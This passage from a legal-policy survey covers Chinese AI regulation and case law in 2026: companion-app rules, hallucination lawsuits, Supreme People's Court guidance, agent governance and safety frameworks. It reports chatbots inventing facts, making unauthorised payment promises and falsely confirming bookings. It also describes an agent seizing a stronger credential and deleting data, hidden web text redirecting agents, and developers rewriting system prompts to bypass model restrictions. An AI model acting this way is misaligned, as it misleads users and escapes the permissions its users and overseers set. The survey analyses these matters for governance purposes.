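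Dong and Wang also criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable users by age alone. A 35-year-old with severe depression gets the same protection as any other adult until she shows signs of distress. They propose testing a user's risk before she can open highly immersive features, and again when her behaviour changes. She would have the right to have a person review the result. They recognise that information about a person's mental state is sensitive and would ban its use for commercial profiling, but their proposal would require companion companies to collect more of it.

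The most important criticism concerns who must perform the duties. The draft defined a provider as any organisation or individual that uses AI to provide companion services. It was unclear whether this included a company that only supplies the underlying model, and the final text handled the problem badly by deleting the definition. The training-data duties in Article 11 make most sense for the company that trains the model, but the duty to contact a user's relative makes sense only for the company that has the relative's phone number. Like the Generative AI Measures, the Companion Measures do not divide these duties between a small firm and the larger company whose model it uses.

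Dong and Wang propose making the app operator responsible for protecting users and responding to emergencies. The model supplier would normally be responsible only for its training data, the basic safety of the model and the security of its interface, because it may not know what its customers are building. If it knew or should have known that a customer was running a high-risk companion service and took no reasonable steps to limit the danger, it would be liable to the extent of its own fault.

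## Civil and criminal liability for AI output in Chinese courts

The Companion Measures and the other AI rules mostly set out companies' duties to the regulator. Anyone harmed by an AI system must sue under general law, chiefly the Civil Code. Chinese courts have reached different results in several cases about "AI hallucination", the tendency of language models to state invented facts as true. One provider won, another had to apologise, and in a third case a blogger who had published an AI tool's output had to pay. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued national guidance on such disputes on 7 September 2026.

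### Three judgments on invented facts

Liu Ruya (2026), in *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？*, describes all three cases for the newspaper Workers' Daily.

| Court | Defendant | What the AI invented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Internet Court | Company that developed a chatbot | Details about a university | Claim dismissed |
| Nanjing Intermediate Court | Operator of a search platform | A prison sentence for a real man | Written apology |
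| Binjiang District Court, Hangzhou | Blogger who published an AI-written article | A company's status as subsidiary of a well-known firm | Corrective statement and 30,000 yuan |

The Hangzhou claimant, Liang, a relative of a student sitting the university entrance exam, asked a chatbot about a university and got wrong information about its campus. When Liang challenged the answer, the chatbot offered to pay 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if it was wrong. It also suggested going to court, according to Zhang Shoukun (2026), in *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导*. Liang sued the company.

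The promise did not bind the company because, in Chinese law, a promise must express the intention of someone who can take on obligations. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot form such an intention. It also refused to treat the promise as the company's own declaration, since nobody at the company had decided to offer Liang money or appointed the chatbot to make offers. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a shop that sets up a chatbot to quote prices and take orders, because the shop has chosen to deal with its customers that way.

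That left a claim in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. The court regarded the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so it applied fault liability. To meet its duty of care, a provider had to review output strictly for toxic, harmful or other information that the law prohibits. It also had to warn users about the system's limits and take the measures usual in the industry to make answers reliable. But the court found no clear legal duty to guarantee that ordinary information was accurate, and thought that checking everything the model generated was beyond existing technology. The company had given adequate warnings, and the court found no fault.

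In Nanjing, a man named Li looked himself up in a search platform's app. The app suggested a related query asking how many years he had been sentenced to, then displayed an AI answer that he had received three years in prison for causing an explosion, with a photograph of him in business dress. Li complained to the operator by email without success, then sued. The court held that the operator had infringed his reputation. It treated the operator as the answer's producer and publisher, with a heightened duty to review content and prevent harm, because the platform had combined and processed the information and displayed the result publicly.

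A commentary printed with Liu Ruya's report attributes the two results to whether each provider took care in proportion to its control over the information. That explains only part of the difference, since neither company chose the false sentence. The kind of harm probably matters more. Liang, who was relying on the answer, received the company's warning and could have checked the campus details with the university. Li's reputation depended on what other people believed, and a warning could not protect him if they ignored it. He had also complained, which gave the operator a chance to correct the answer.

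The Binjiang case concerned a user's liability for publishing AI output. A blogger published an AI-written article that presented an unrelated business as an important subsidiary of a well-known company, which sued him for damaging its commercial reputation. The court found him at fault because he had published the article for profit, knowing that it came from an AI and might be false, and had neither checked it nor labelled it prominently. He was an ordinary user with no control over the model, but he could have checked the ownership claim before publishing it.

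### The Supreme People's Court's rules for providers and users

None of these judgments binds courts elsewhere in China. The Supreme People's Court issued the 24-article *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026, "the 2026 Opinions") to make decisions more consistent. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the 2026 Opinions are a judicial policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. They create no new law, but lower courts are likely to follow them.

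Article 3 makes fault liability the default for harm involving AI. A court may depart from it only where a law expressly provides for presumed fault, which requires the defendant to prove it was not at fault, or strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. To judge fault, the court considers where and how people used the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how far its risks could spread. It also considers what precautions the developer or provider took, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

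Article 3 lists autonomy as a factor but does not specify whether it increases or reduces the provider's fault. A more autonomous system gives its provider less control over each output, which could reduce the provider's fault. But releasing a system that nobody can control could itself be careless. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, welcomes the Opinions but thinks the standard for finding fault is still not practical enough.

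Suppose the neighbour whose criminal record the chatbot invented writes to the small firm that runs it. Under Article 7, the notice must include preliminary evidence, such as a screenshot, and the neighbour's real identity. If the firm does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the system from generating the statement, it is liable for the harm caused. The article does not define "promptly" in hours or days.

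The Court adapted this rule from Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which deals with posts that users upload to a platform. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, explains that a victim can normally send the platform a link to the post so that the platform can delete it. A chatbot's false answer doesn't exist until the model generates it, so there may be no link to send and nothing to delete. The 2026 Opinions therefore do not require a web address, and the expected measures include stopping the model from generating the false answer and blocking prompts that lead to it.

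The small firm would have to choose how broad a filter to use. Blocking every answer that contains the neighbour's name would also block accurate answers and answers about other people with the same name. Blocking only one question might fail when someone rephrased it.

Article 7 also covers users who deliberately induce harmful output. If a user keeps prompting a chatbot until it produces a defamatory story about a neighbour, the user is liable for the harm. The provider can also become liable if it receives a notice and doesn't promptly stop generating the content or block the prompts. Under Article 1195, a provider that ignores a notice shares liability with the user for the additional harm.

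A lawsuit may take too long to protect a victim. Liu Yan (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reports a court official's example of a person whose face appears in a fake sexual video. If the victim can show that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, a court can order the user to stop and the AI provider to take necessary measures.

### The notice rule and the content producer

Li would probably still win under Article 7 if his email identified him and contained enough evidence, but the reasoning would be different. The Nanjing court based its decision on the operator's duty to review content it had produced and published, which would exist even if nobody had complained.

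The Supreme People's Court is more sympathetic to providers. In CCTV's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026), Zhou Jiahai, director of the Court's research office, argues that providers cannot foresee what every user will type, and that courts cannot require them to predict, review and intercept every infringing answer in advance, given the volume. On this view, Li would have found it much harder to win if he had sued without complaining first.

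Article 7 narrows the Nanjing reasoning without overruling it. A provider that ignores a notice is liable, but liability does not require notice. A provider that launched a search feature without testing whether it defamed people might be at fault under Article 3 even before anyone complained.

A platform can also be liable without notice. Article 1197 of the Civil Code makes it jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights and did nothing. Chinese lawyers call this the "red flag" rule. Jiang Peishan (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, reports that the Court's adjudication committee would not rule out applying it to AI providers who ignored obvious infringement. The 2026 Opinions contain no separate article on this. A hallucination involves no infringing user, so a court would have to apply Article 1197 by analogy. An answer that attributes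 a serious crime to a named private individual and shows his photograph would be a strong candidate for the rule, because software could look for that combination.

The notice rule normally protects carriers, so it is harder to reconcile with Article 9 of the Generative AI Measures, which treats providers as content producers. A newspaper that invents a criminal conviction, for example, cannot avoid liability by waiting for the victim to complain. According to Jiang, the drafters defended the analogy between providers and carriers by arguing that harm from generative AI closely resembles traditional online infringement.

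One plausible reconciliation is that "producer" describes the provider's position before the regulator, while a court still has to find fault under the Civil Code. The CAC could therefore require a provider to correct an answer even if a court would award the victim nothing. The Opinions' introduction lists eight laws, including the Civil Code and the Cybersecurity Law, but does not name the Generative AI Measures, which rank below all of them. Courts can still use the Measures as evidence of proper care, and a provider that neglects a duty of care in them may be at fault for that reason. Liu Ruya notes that several hallucination judgments have cited the Measures.

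### Service or product

The choice between fault and strict liability depends largely on whether a chatbot is a service or a product. Under Chinese law, even a careful producer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product. Tao Qian, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Zhang Shoukun that generative AI platforms provide a service and should be liable only for fault. She would look at whether the platform met its statutory duties and took the care expected of a platform manager. She also worries that heavy compliance burdens would hold back a young industry.

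Other scholars disagree. Xu Wei (2026), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, finds scholars divided among fault, presumed fault, strict liability and standards that vary with the setting. The best argument for presumed fault is that Li would struggle to prove what the operator had neglected. He could show a court the false answer, but he could not see the model's training data, test results or operating logs.

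The 2026 Opinions keep the ordinary fault requirement but are meant to make fault easier to prove. Sun explains that courts can collect or preserve evidence that a party cannot obtain. If a party controls electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court can presume that the other side's claim is true. In copyright cases, the claimant must first show that the AI generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the protected work. According to Liu Yan, a developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model operates.

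These rules bring ordinary fault closer to presumed fault, but the difference still matters when complete evidence is inconclusive. If a provider hands over all its logs and they do not show whether it was careless, the claimant loses under ordinary fault and wins under presumed fault.

Under Sun's reading of the Opinions, product liability applies to self-driving cars and other physical AI products. A court deciding whether such a product is defective considers its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user had. Generative AI remains under fault liability even in medicine and finance, where the provider must take greater care. If a robot handed a patient the wrong pill, its manufacturer could therefore be strictly liable, but a patient who took the same pill on a chatbot's advice would have to prove fault. The EU's revised product liability rules, by contrast,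 treat software itself as a product.

Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at the same university as Tao, proposes "safe harbours", precautions that would shield a company from liability if it took them. But she would not let platforms use hallucination as a general excuse. In her interview with Zhang Shoukun, she argues that responsibility should depend on how general the model is, how risky the use is and how the company designed the product. A platform that encouraged users to rely on it unreasonably would lose the excuse.

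The case that prompted the interview illustrates her point. On 18 May 2026, a diner in Zhenjiang asked an AI app to reserve a table. The app confirmed the booking, including the time and number of guests, and told the diner to mention the reservation on arrival. The restaurant did not accept bookings through the app, and the app's customer service admitted that it could not pass information to restaurants. When the newspaper's reporter later made the same request, the app replied that it could not make bookings directly. So the company evidently could have prevented the false confirmation, and a court would take that into account under Article 3. The diner also had less reason for doubt than Liang, since many apps do book tables.

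An AI agent that can make real bookings could cause larger losses, for example by paying for the wrong flight. The Supreme People's Court's outline of the 24 articles lists no separate rule for agents. A court would have to use the general factors in Article 3, including autonomy, and decide whether the user had authorised the purchase.

People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that the Opinions also allow courts to find no liability where someone supplied code modules free under an open-source licence and publicly explained their functions and security risks. This could protect a volunteer whose code ends up in a defamatory chatbot. Fang considers the limits of exemption for open and closed models still unclear, so the protection may not cover a large company that publishes a free model and sells services built on it.

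### How to measure the harm

A claimant who proves fault must still show harm, which is difficult when the chatbot's output appeared only in one user's private conversation. Xu argues that harm to reputation depends on whether people believe what they read. Users who understand language models should not take every answer as true, especially after a clear warning, but many people do believe chatbots, and he expects their trust to grow. He would therefore accept false output as preliminary evidence of harm and let the provider try to prove that no harm occurred.

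He considers privacy simpler. If a chatbot reveals someone's medical history, the harm exists even if only one user has seen it, because anyone else could ask the same question. How often the chatbot has revealed the history affects only the amount of compensation.

Xu wants damages to stay low because he sees providers as negligent rather than malicious and thinks one-to-one conversations usually limit the audience. Courts would normally have to estimate a sum, since the victim's loss and the provider's profit are both hard to calculate, and would usually award nothing for mental distress. A user who forwards the false answer and causes further harm should pay for that harm. The victim would pay for the first notice, because the provider was probably not at fault before receiving it. If the provider ignored a valid notice, it would pay for any later ones.

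Xu would also allow compensation for some future harm. If 500 people a year ask about the neighbour and the chatbot invents the conviction in 2% of its answers, about ten people a year would see it. If a filter cut the rate to 0.02%, only one person every ten years would see it, and compensation for future answers would make little sense. Xu would have technical experts estimate the probability of future harm for the court, as of the hearing.

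Xu's view of apologies conflicts with the Nanjing judgment. He considers an apology unsuitable for generative AI and prefers that the provider send a correction to users who saw the false content, or publish one on a dedicated page. A correction would probably do more for Li's reputation than a letter to Li, because it could reach people who had seen the false claim that he caused an explosion. Sending it to those users would work only if the provider had kept records of who saw the answer. Xu's article, published in October 2026, also treats Chinese judgments on personality rights as still to come, although the Nanjing court had already given one.

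His case for low awards is weaker for a search engine than for a private chat, because a platform may show the same AI answer to everyone who searches for a name. Low awards would also give providers little financial reason to prevent harm if few victims sue. Jiang reports that the Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee took the firmer position that companies cannot profit without bearing responsibility, but that does not settle how large awards should be.

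### Drivers and carmakers

Assisted driving raises the question of how to divide liability when a person and a machine both contribute to an accident. Liu Xi (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, describes a common pattern in which the system switches itself off about a second before a crash, returning control to a driver who was legally responsible all along but may have no time to react.

Under the 2026 Opinions, a carmaker or seller is liable if a product defect caused an accident. If a defect and the driver's own fault combined to cause the same harm, the victim can claim against both the driver and the carmaker or seller. Shen Weixing, of Tsinghua University, explains in CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each liable party then pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares.

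If a pedestrian suffers losses of 300,000 yuan and the court finds the driver 70% responsible, the driver owes 210,000 yuan and the carmaker 90,000. If the court cannot determine the shares, each owes 150,000. The pedestrian cannot normally collect the driver's share from the carmaker, so it matters whether the driver is insured.

A pedestrian would struggle to prove a defect without the car's data. CCTV News' *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026) reports that courts can require carmakers, sellers and operators to provide complete and truthful driving records as far as the case requires. The records could show whether the system switched off too late or the driver ignored earlier warnings. The Opinions also allow consumers to claim against companies that misrepresent how automated a car is, such as a seller that advertises driver assistance as "self-driving".

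### Criminal liability of users and developers

A carmaker's share of civil liability does not reduce the driver's criminal responsibility. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published five guiding cases on road safety crimes. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that drivers remain fully responsible for safety after switching on assisted driving. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that this applied to a man convicted of dangerous driving in one of the cases, even though he had left the driver's seat. Under Article 20 of the 2026 Opinions, prosecutors can also charge drivers who fit a device to deceive the car's monitoring system and then cause an accident that amounts to a crime.

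Developers are usually less directly involved in the harm. The 2026 Opinions call for severe punishment of people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes, but caution in dealing with innovative research and applications.

The prosecution of two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, shows that developers can face prison. According to Chinese press reports from January 2026, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both in September 2025 of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Both appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned without a ruling. The reports predate any appeal judgment, so the convictions and sentences may not have stood.

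The first court put great weight on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service gives its model before a conversation begins. It found that the developers had written and changed these instructions to get around the model's restrictions so that it could keep producing sexual content. Although the developers did not write the individual replies, the court in effect treated their instructions as a way of producing obscene material. The instructions were also evidence of their intent.

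A serious objection to this reasoning is that the offence was designed for works such as books and films, whose producers know what is in them, whereas each reply also depended on what a user typed, and the conversations were private. The prosecution's case is stronger if the developers knew that their instructions would regularly lead to obscene replies and charged users for access. It would be much weaker against a developer who only failed to filter out a few explicit answers, because carelessness would not establish intent.

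The court convicted the two developers because of what they had done to the system. By that reasoning, an engineer who rewrote a system prompt could be guilty even if no algorithm filing named her.

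## AI agents: the ethics review, the guidelines and the safety framework of 2026

In 2026 Chinese authorities issued three documents that apply while companies are still designing, testing or running AI systems. Courts, by contrast, usually decide who is responsible for a system after it has done harm. Two of the documents deal at length with AI agents, which can book a flight, delete a file or change a patient's medication as well as answer questions. An industry pact on agents followed in November.

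| Document | Date | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial measures on AI ethics review | 3 April 2026 | The industry ministry and nine other agencies | Binding, with penalties under other laws |
| Agent Opinions | 8 May 2026 | The CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry | Government policy, with no penalties of their own |
| Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | The national cybersecurity standards committee | Guidance |
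| Self-discipline pact on agents | 4 November 2026 | 20 companies and other organisations | A voluntary promise |

Only the ethics measures are binding, and they were not written specifically for agents.

### Ethics review inside the organisation

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates all 37 articles of the measures and dates their issue to 3 April 2026. They took effect the same day under Article 37, so organisations had no transition period. They cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They can therefore apply to a laboratory that offers nothing to the public, which the Generative AI Measures would not cover.

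Suppose a company is developing an agent that monitors diabetic patients in hospital and adjusts their insulin. The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee with a plan that describes the algorithms, data sources, tests and expected users. She also submits a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed commitment to research ethics. If the company has no committee, or its committee can't handle the case, she applies to a service centre, a body that reviews projects for other organisations under official supervision.

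The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend an ordinary review, and outside advisers may give opinions but not vote. The members consider the project's benefit to people, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy protection. To assess controllability, they ask whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" the system's basic operation. For the insulin agent, this should mean that a nurse can see the next dose and stop it. An algorithm filing hardly covers this kind of human oversight. But the measures set no minimum standard, such as how quickly the nurse must be able to act, so the committee decides whether the nurse has enough control.

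| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Committee's decision | 30 days after it accepts the application, or longer in complex cases |
| Applicant's appeal to the same committee | Three working days |
| New decision, if the appeal has good grounds | Seven working days |
| Outside expert review, for listed projects | 30 days after the application |
| Emergency review | Generally 72 hours, or 36 hours for the committee's part if experts must also review the project |
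| Follow-up review | Generally at least every 12 months, or every six months for listed projects |

Two members can handle a simplified review if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if the company wants to make a small change to an approved plan. If either member objects or has doubts, the case goes to the full procedure.

The committee can approve a project, demand changes or reject it, and can later suspend or end a project it approved. The committee is formally independent, but members who work for the company may find it hard to block a product their colleagues' jobs depend on. The organisation must register its committee on a national platform and submit annual reports, which officials can inspect. For violations, Article 32 refers officials to the laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress.

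### Projects that need outside experts

An annex to the measures lists three kinds of work that need a further review by experts from outside the organisation:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, life or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety risks or risks to personal health.

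The insulin agent belongs in the last of these groups. Once the company's committee has approved it, the company applies to the provincial authorities, or to the relevant national department if it is a state-owned enterprise under the central government. An expert group then reviews whether the committee's opinion was reasonable and complied with the rules, and the company's committee makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion. The two reviews could take 60 days, not counting time spent preparing documents.

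The experts review the committee's judgement, and the measures do not require them to run the agent or watch a nurse try to stop it. Article 24 also does not specify what happens if the committee disagrees with them. A company would take a serious risk by going ahead against their advice, but the text doesn't quite give the experts a veto.

An AI agent that books flights is probably not on the list, even if it can spend a lot of its user's money. An agent that helps engineers train new AI models is harder to classify, because officials could argue that this work involves "safety risks", but the annex does not mention AI research. The ministries responsible for the list can amend it as technology changes.

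Under Article 26, a listed project may not need expert review if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and if that procedure covers ethical requirements. The exemption makes sense for systems that influence public opinion, because the public-opinion trigger for expert review is worded almost the same as the one for filing, and many of these systems must file anyway. It makes less sense for a highly autonomous agent, because the tests in the large-model filing mainly concern a model's output, and an agent could pass them without anyone checking whether its user can stop it. Whether such an agent is exempt depends on how officials read the condition about ethical requirements. The committee must still conduct its own review in any case.

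According to Geopolitechs' commentary, companies must also submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. None of the measures' 37 articles requires this, though local offices may ask for such proof in practice.

### What the Agent Opinions are

The Agent Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. This definition depends on a product's capabilities rather than its name, so the companion "agents" that Doubao and Qwen removed in July would probably not qualify if they only talked.

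Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the Opinions as guidelines and gives no effective date for them. The date 15 July 2026 is that of the Companion Measures, though some commentators say the Opinions became enforceable then. The Opinions are policy guidance for the agencies that write rules and standards, so a regulator who wants to punish a company for a badly designed agent needs another legal basis.

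The policy aims to promote AI agents while controlling their risks, an approach Geopolitechs sums up as "deploy first, govern along the way". In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official says that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions have led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour. The official also cites the State Council's target of more than 70% adoption by 2027 for products such as agents and a new generation of smart devices. The Opinions accordingly list 19 uses the government wants to promote, in fields from scientific research to social governance.

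### Three classes of decision

Item 6 of the Opinions deals most directly with control. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. The agent must stay within the authorisation. The user must keep the right to know what the agent decides alone and the ultimate power over those decisions.

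The Opinions do not assign any particular decision to a class. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an article on the technology site Huxiu, gives a useful example for applying them. A woman tells the agent on her phone to book a flight to Shanghai next week with a budget of 5,000 yuan (about US$700). The agent reads her calendar, confirms her identity details, compares prices, chooses a flight, orders the ticket, pays and enters the trip in her calendar. It may later have to change the flight or ask for a refund.

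| Class | A plausible example from the trip |
|---|---|
| Only the user decides | Raising the budget above 5,000 yuan |
| The agent decides with authorisation | Buying a ticket within the budget |
| The agent decides alone | Comparing prices and updating the calendar |

Other designers could set these limits differently. One might let the agent accept a non-refundable fare because it is within the budget, while another would have the agent ask first. If the airline cancels the flight, the agent might treat rebooking as part of the original task, though the woman may no longer want to travel. The Opinions leave such choices to later standards and, for now, largely to companies.

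### How a user could keep the ultimate decision

An agent may decide alone while its user keeps the ultimate decision, which sounds contradictory. Whether the two can be combined depends on the action.

A calendar entry is the easy case. The agent adds the flight without asking, and the woman sees it later and deletes it if it is wrong. Her decision prevails because she can easily undo what the agent did. A refundable ticket is similar, as long as she notices the mistake before the refund period ends.

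Suppose instead that the agent sees a clash in her calendar and emails a client to cancel a meeting. She can apologise, but she can't take the message back once the client has read it. If the agent told her about the email and waited ten minutes before sending it, she could stop it, but only if she was looking at her phone. The delay wouldn't help if she was asleep.

Even a delay defeats the purpose of some actions. An agent that sells shares when their price falls is useful only if it acts at once, and a cancelled order may cost its owner more than a bad one. The owner can only set rules beforehand, such as which shares the agent may sell and how many, so she has made a decision about the agent but has no real power over the individual sale.

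Asking the user to approve every step would not solve the problem. If an agent takes 300 small steps a day and she needs 20 seconds to consider each one, approving them would take 100 minutes a day. She would soon start tapping "yes" without reading, and her approval would mean as little as a clerk's signature on a decision made by a machine. The right to know raises the same difficulty, since 300 notices inform her less well than a short summary that lists the unusual actions first.

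Under a sensible reading of item 6, an agent could therefore decide on hard-to-reverse actions alone only if the user had set narrow limits for them. The Opinions do not use reversibility as a test, although it would give companies clearer guidance than the word "ultimate".

### Keeping an agent within its authorisation

Limits also have to hold when the agent makes mistakes or other people try to trick it. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reports that Wei Tao, chief technology security officer of the payments company Ant Group, told a national computing conference that agents are clever but naive and very easy to mislead. They work mainly from natural language, which is ambiguous, so it is hard to state a task's limits precisely. A web page could contain hidden text telling the travel agent to buy a more expensive seat.

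Huxiu's article describes a safeguard called an action control layer. It turns the user's instruction into a record that software can check, with the name of the person who gave it, the budget and an expiry date. Before the agent uses a tool, a separate program compares the request with the record and checks the agent's identity and the risk. It can block the action, delay it or ask the user. This program is independent of the model, so it can still block an action that a misleading web page has led the model to request.

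Under the article's rule, when one agent hands part of a task to another, the second agent's permissions must be a subset of the first's (*P*(second) ⊆ *P*(first)). This prevents the second agent from opening an account that the first could not open, but it does not limit total spending. If the travel agent gives a flight agent and a hotel agent 5,000 yuan each, both are within the original limit, but together they can spend 10,000. The control program must also check that the combined amounts do not exceed the original budget.

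An agent may also bypass the approval process. People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) cites a list of ten agent risks that China's state institute for the industrial internet published on 6 November. One risk is that an agent finds and uses a more powerful credential without asking its user. This leaves no record of approval, and the agent may then delete data. The article also reports that the industry ministry has brought agents pre-installed on devices into its controls on which devices may connect to the network. This could give the government more power over phone agents than the Opinions do.

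Yicai's legal commentary *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026) would attribute an agent's acts to the user who clearly authorised them, by analogy with the Civil Code's rules on representation, without treating the agent as a legal person. A woman who asked an agent for a flight, for example, would have to pay for one that fits her instructions. In the Hangzhou case, by contrast, nobody at the company had authorised the chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan.

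The commentary mainly opposes a rule under which an agent would need permission from each app as well as from its user. It cites an American case in which Amazon tried to stop the AI company Perplexity's agent from shopping on its site. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity, reasoning that the user was the one who accessed Amazon. This view gives users more freedom to choose an agent, but it could also make them responsible for acts they did not foresee. The commentary concedes that a single general consent may not match the tasks an agent later performs, and that the scope of that consent may be hard to establish in a dispute.

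### Filing, testing and recall

Item 11 of the Opinions proposes different controls depending on where people use an agent and what effects it may have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator would decide which uses to permit, and could require filing, testing and recalls as existing laws and standards allow. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own compliance assessments, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-discipline.

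The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors in this item. Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment for agents in finance, medicine, government, the courts and public security, among others. Item 3 supports mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, which is consistent with that expectation.

The regulator would learn from a filing who had built the insulin agent, what it could do and which hospitals used it. Testing could then show whether the agent gave safe doses when a sensor failed or a nurse entered the wrong weight. Without such a test, the filing would mostly identify who should receive complaints.

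Recall is less familiar for software. A carmaker asks owners to bring a car to a garage, but a company that runs an agent on its own servers could disable the faulty version for every hospital within minutes. The hospitals would then need another way to treat patients in the meantime. If customers had installed copies on their own computers, the company might depend on them to remove the faulty version. A recall also cannot undo a dose the agent has already given. The Opinions also call for tools to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and these would have to prevent much of the harm before a recall.

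Dividing agents by sector will miss some dangerous ones. An assistant that arranges meetings may be able to access a company's payroll and delete files, even though it sounds like low-risk office software. A medical agent that only finds articles for doctors can do much less damage on its own. Item 11 mentions potential impact as well as setting, so regulators could take an agent's permissions into account, but companies have an incentive to describe a powerful assistant as an ordinary office tool.

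In finance, the Opinions allow tighter controls on AI agents but also promote their wider use. Hualong Net's *银行智能体守牢风险底线* (2026) reports that the Opinions encourage the use of agents to help identify risks in credit approval, monitor transactions and check compliance.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Xinhua's website and others published a more detailed industry guide on 10 June 2026, according to Xinhua's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026). It grades the security of assistant agents from L1 to L5, the highest grade, at which an agent should withstand persistent and sophisticated attacks. The guide requires a person to review high-risk operations and, in financial services, any operation involving funds. It also provides for document checks, attempts to break into the system and tests of its business functions. The requirement to review all operations involving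 funds is easier to verify than the Opinions' promise of an ultimate decision, but the guide is an industry document, and its publishers cannot fine a bank that ignores it.

### Framework 3.0 and human control

The standards committee released version 3.0 of its safety framework at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement on the CAC's news account, states that the committee prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 appeared in 2024 and 2025.

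The framework is not mandatory. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Courts might also consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, as they can with the Generative AI Measures.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sets out five principles. The one on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Another calls for timely measures against threats to human survival, public interests and national security. The general introduction to the principles supports research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks. The framework still names innovation as the first priority.

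The framework grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Appendix 1 covers this grading. This separates cases that a list of sectors would group together. For example, a hospital agent that suggests insulin doses to one doctor presents a different risk from one that sets doses automatically in 1,000 hospitals, where one faulty update could harm many patients before anyone compared their records.

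### Who does what under the framework

The framework is meant to clarify the safety responsibilities of model developers, service providers and system users. Its guidance has separate parts on developing models and algorithms, building and deploying applications, running those applications, and using them. One company may do several of these things. In the travel example, a laboratory trains the model, a travel company turns it into an agent and runs it, and the woman uses it.

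This is a better starting point than the Companion Measures, which do not divide duties between a model supplier and the firm that runs the app, though the framework is still only guidance. If the laboratory and the travel company blame each other for a wrong booking, the framework might help a judge see who controlled what, but it can't impose a division of duties that conflicts with their contract.

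CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes the wider arrangement, in which government departments improve the rules and standards and monitor the results, while companies build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, outlines a combination of self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators. The third-party checks may be the hardest to provide. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says in the same report that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

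### Risks over an agent's life

Framework 3.0 devotes Appendix 2 to managing the risks of agents. According to Huxiu's article, the framework covers an agent's design, deployment, user instructions, planning, tool use, memory, output and retirement. A single test before launch can't cover all of these, because the agent's tools may change and false information may enter its memory after launch.

The main text describes four groups of agent risks, which are easy to see in the travel example:

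- **Identity and permissions:** someone steals the agent's credentials, or the woman has given it access to more accounts than the trip requires.
- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands "next week", or an attacker replaces its goal.
- **Tools:** a compromised booking service returns false prices.
- **Memory:** the agent stores the wrong passport number and uses it again, or someone extracts the number later.

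Retiring an agent deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the travel company closes its service but leaves the agent with access to her email and bank account, a thief may be able to use credentials that nobody is monitoring. Revoking them would take little effort, and someone has to be responsible for doing it.

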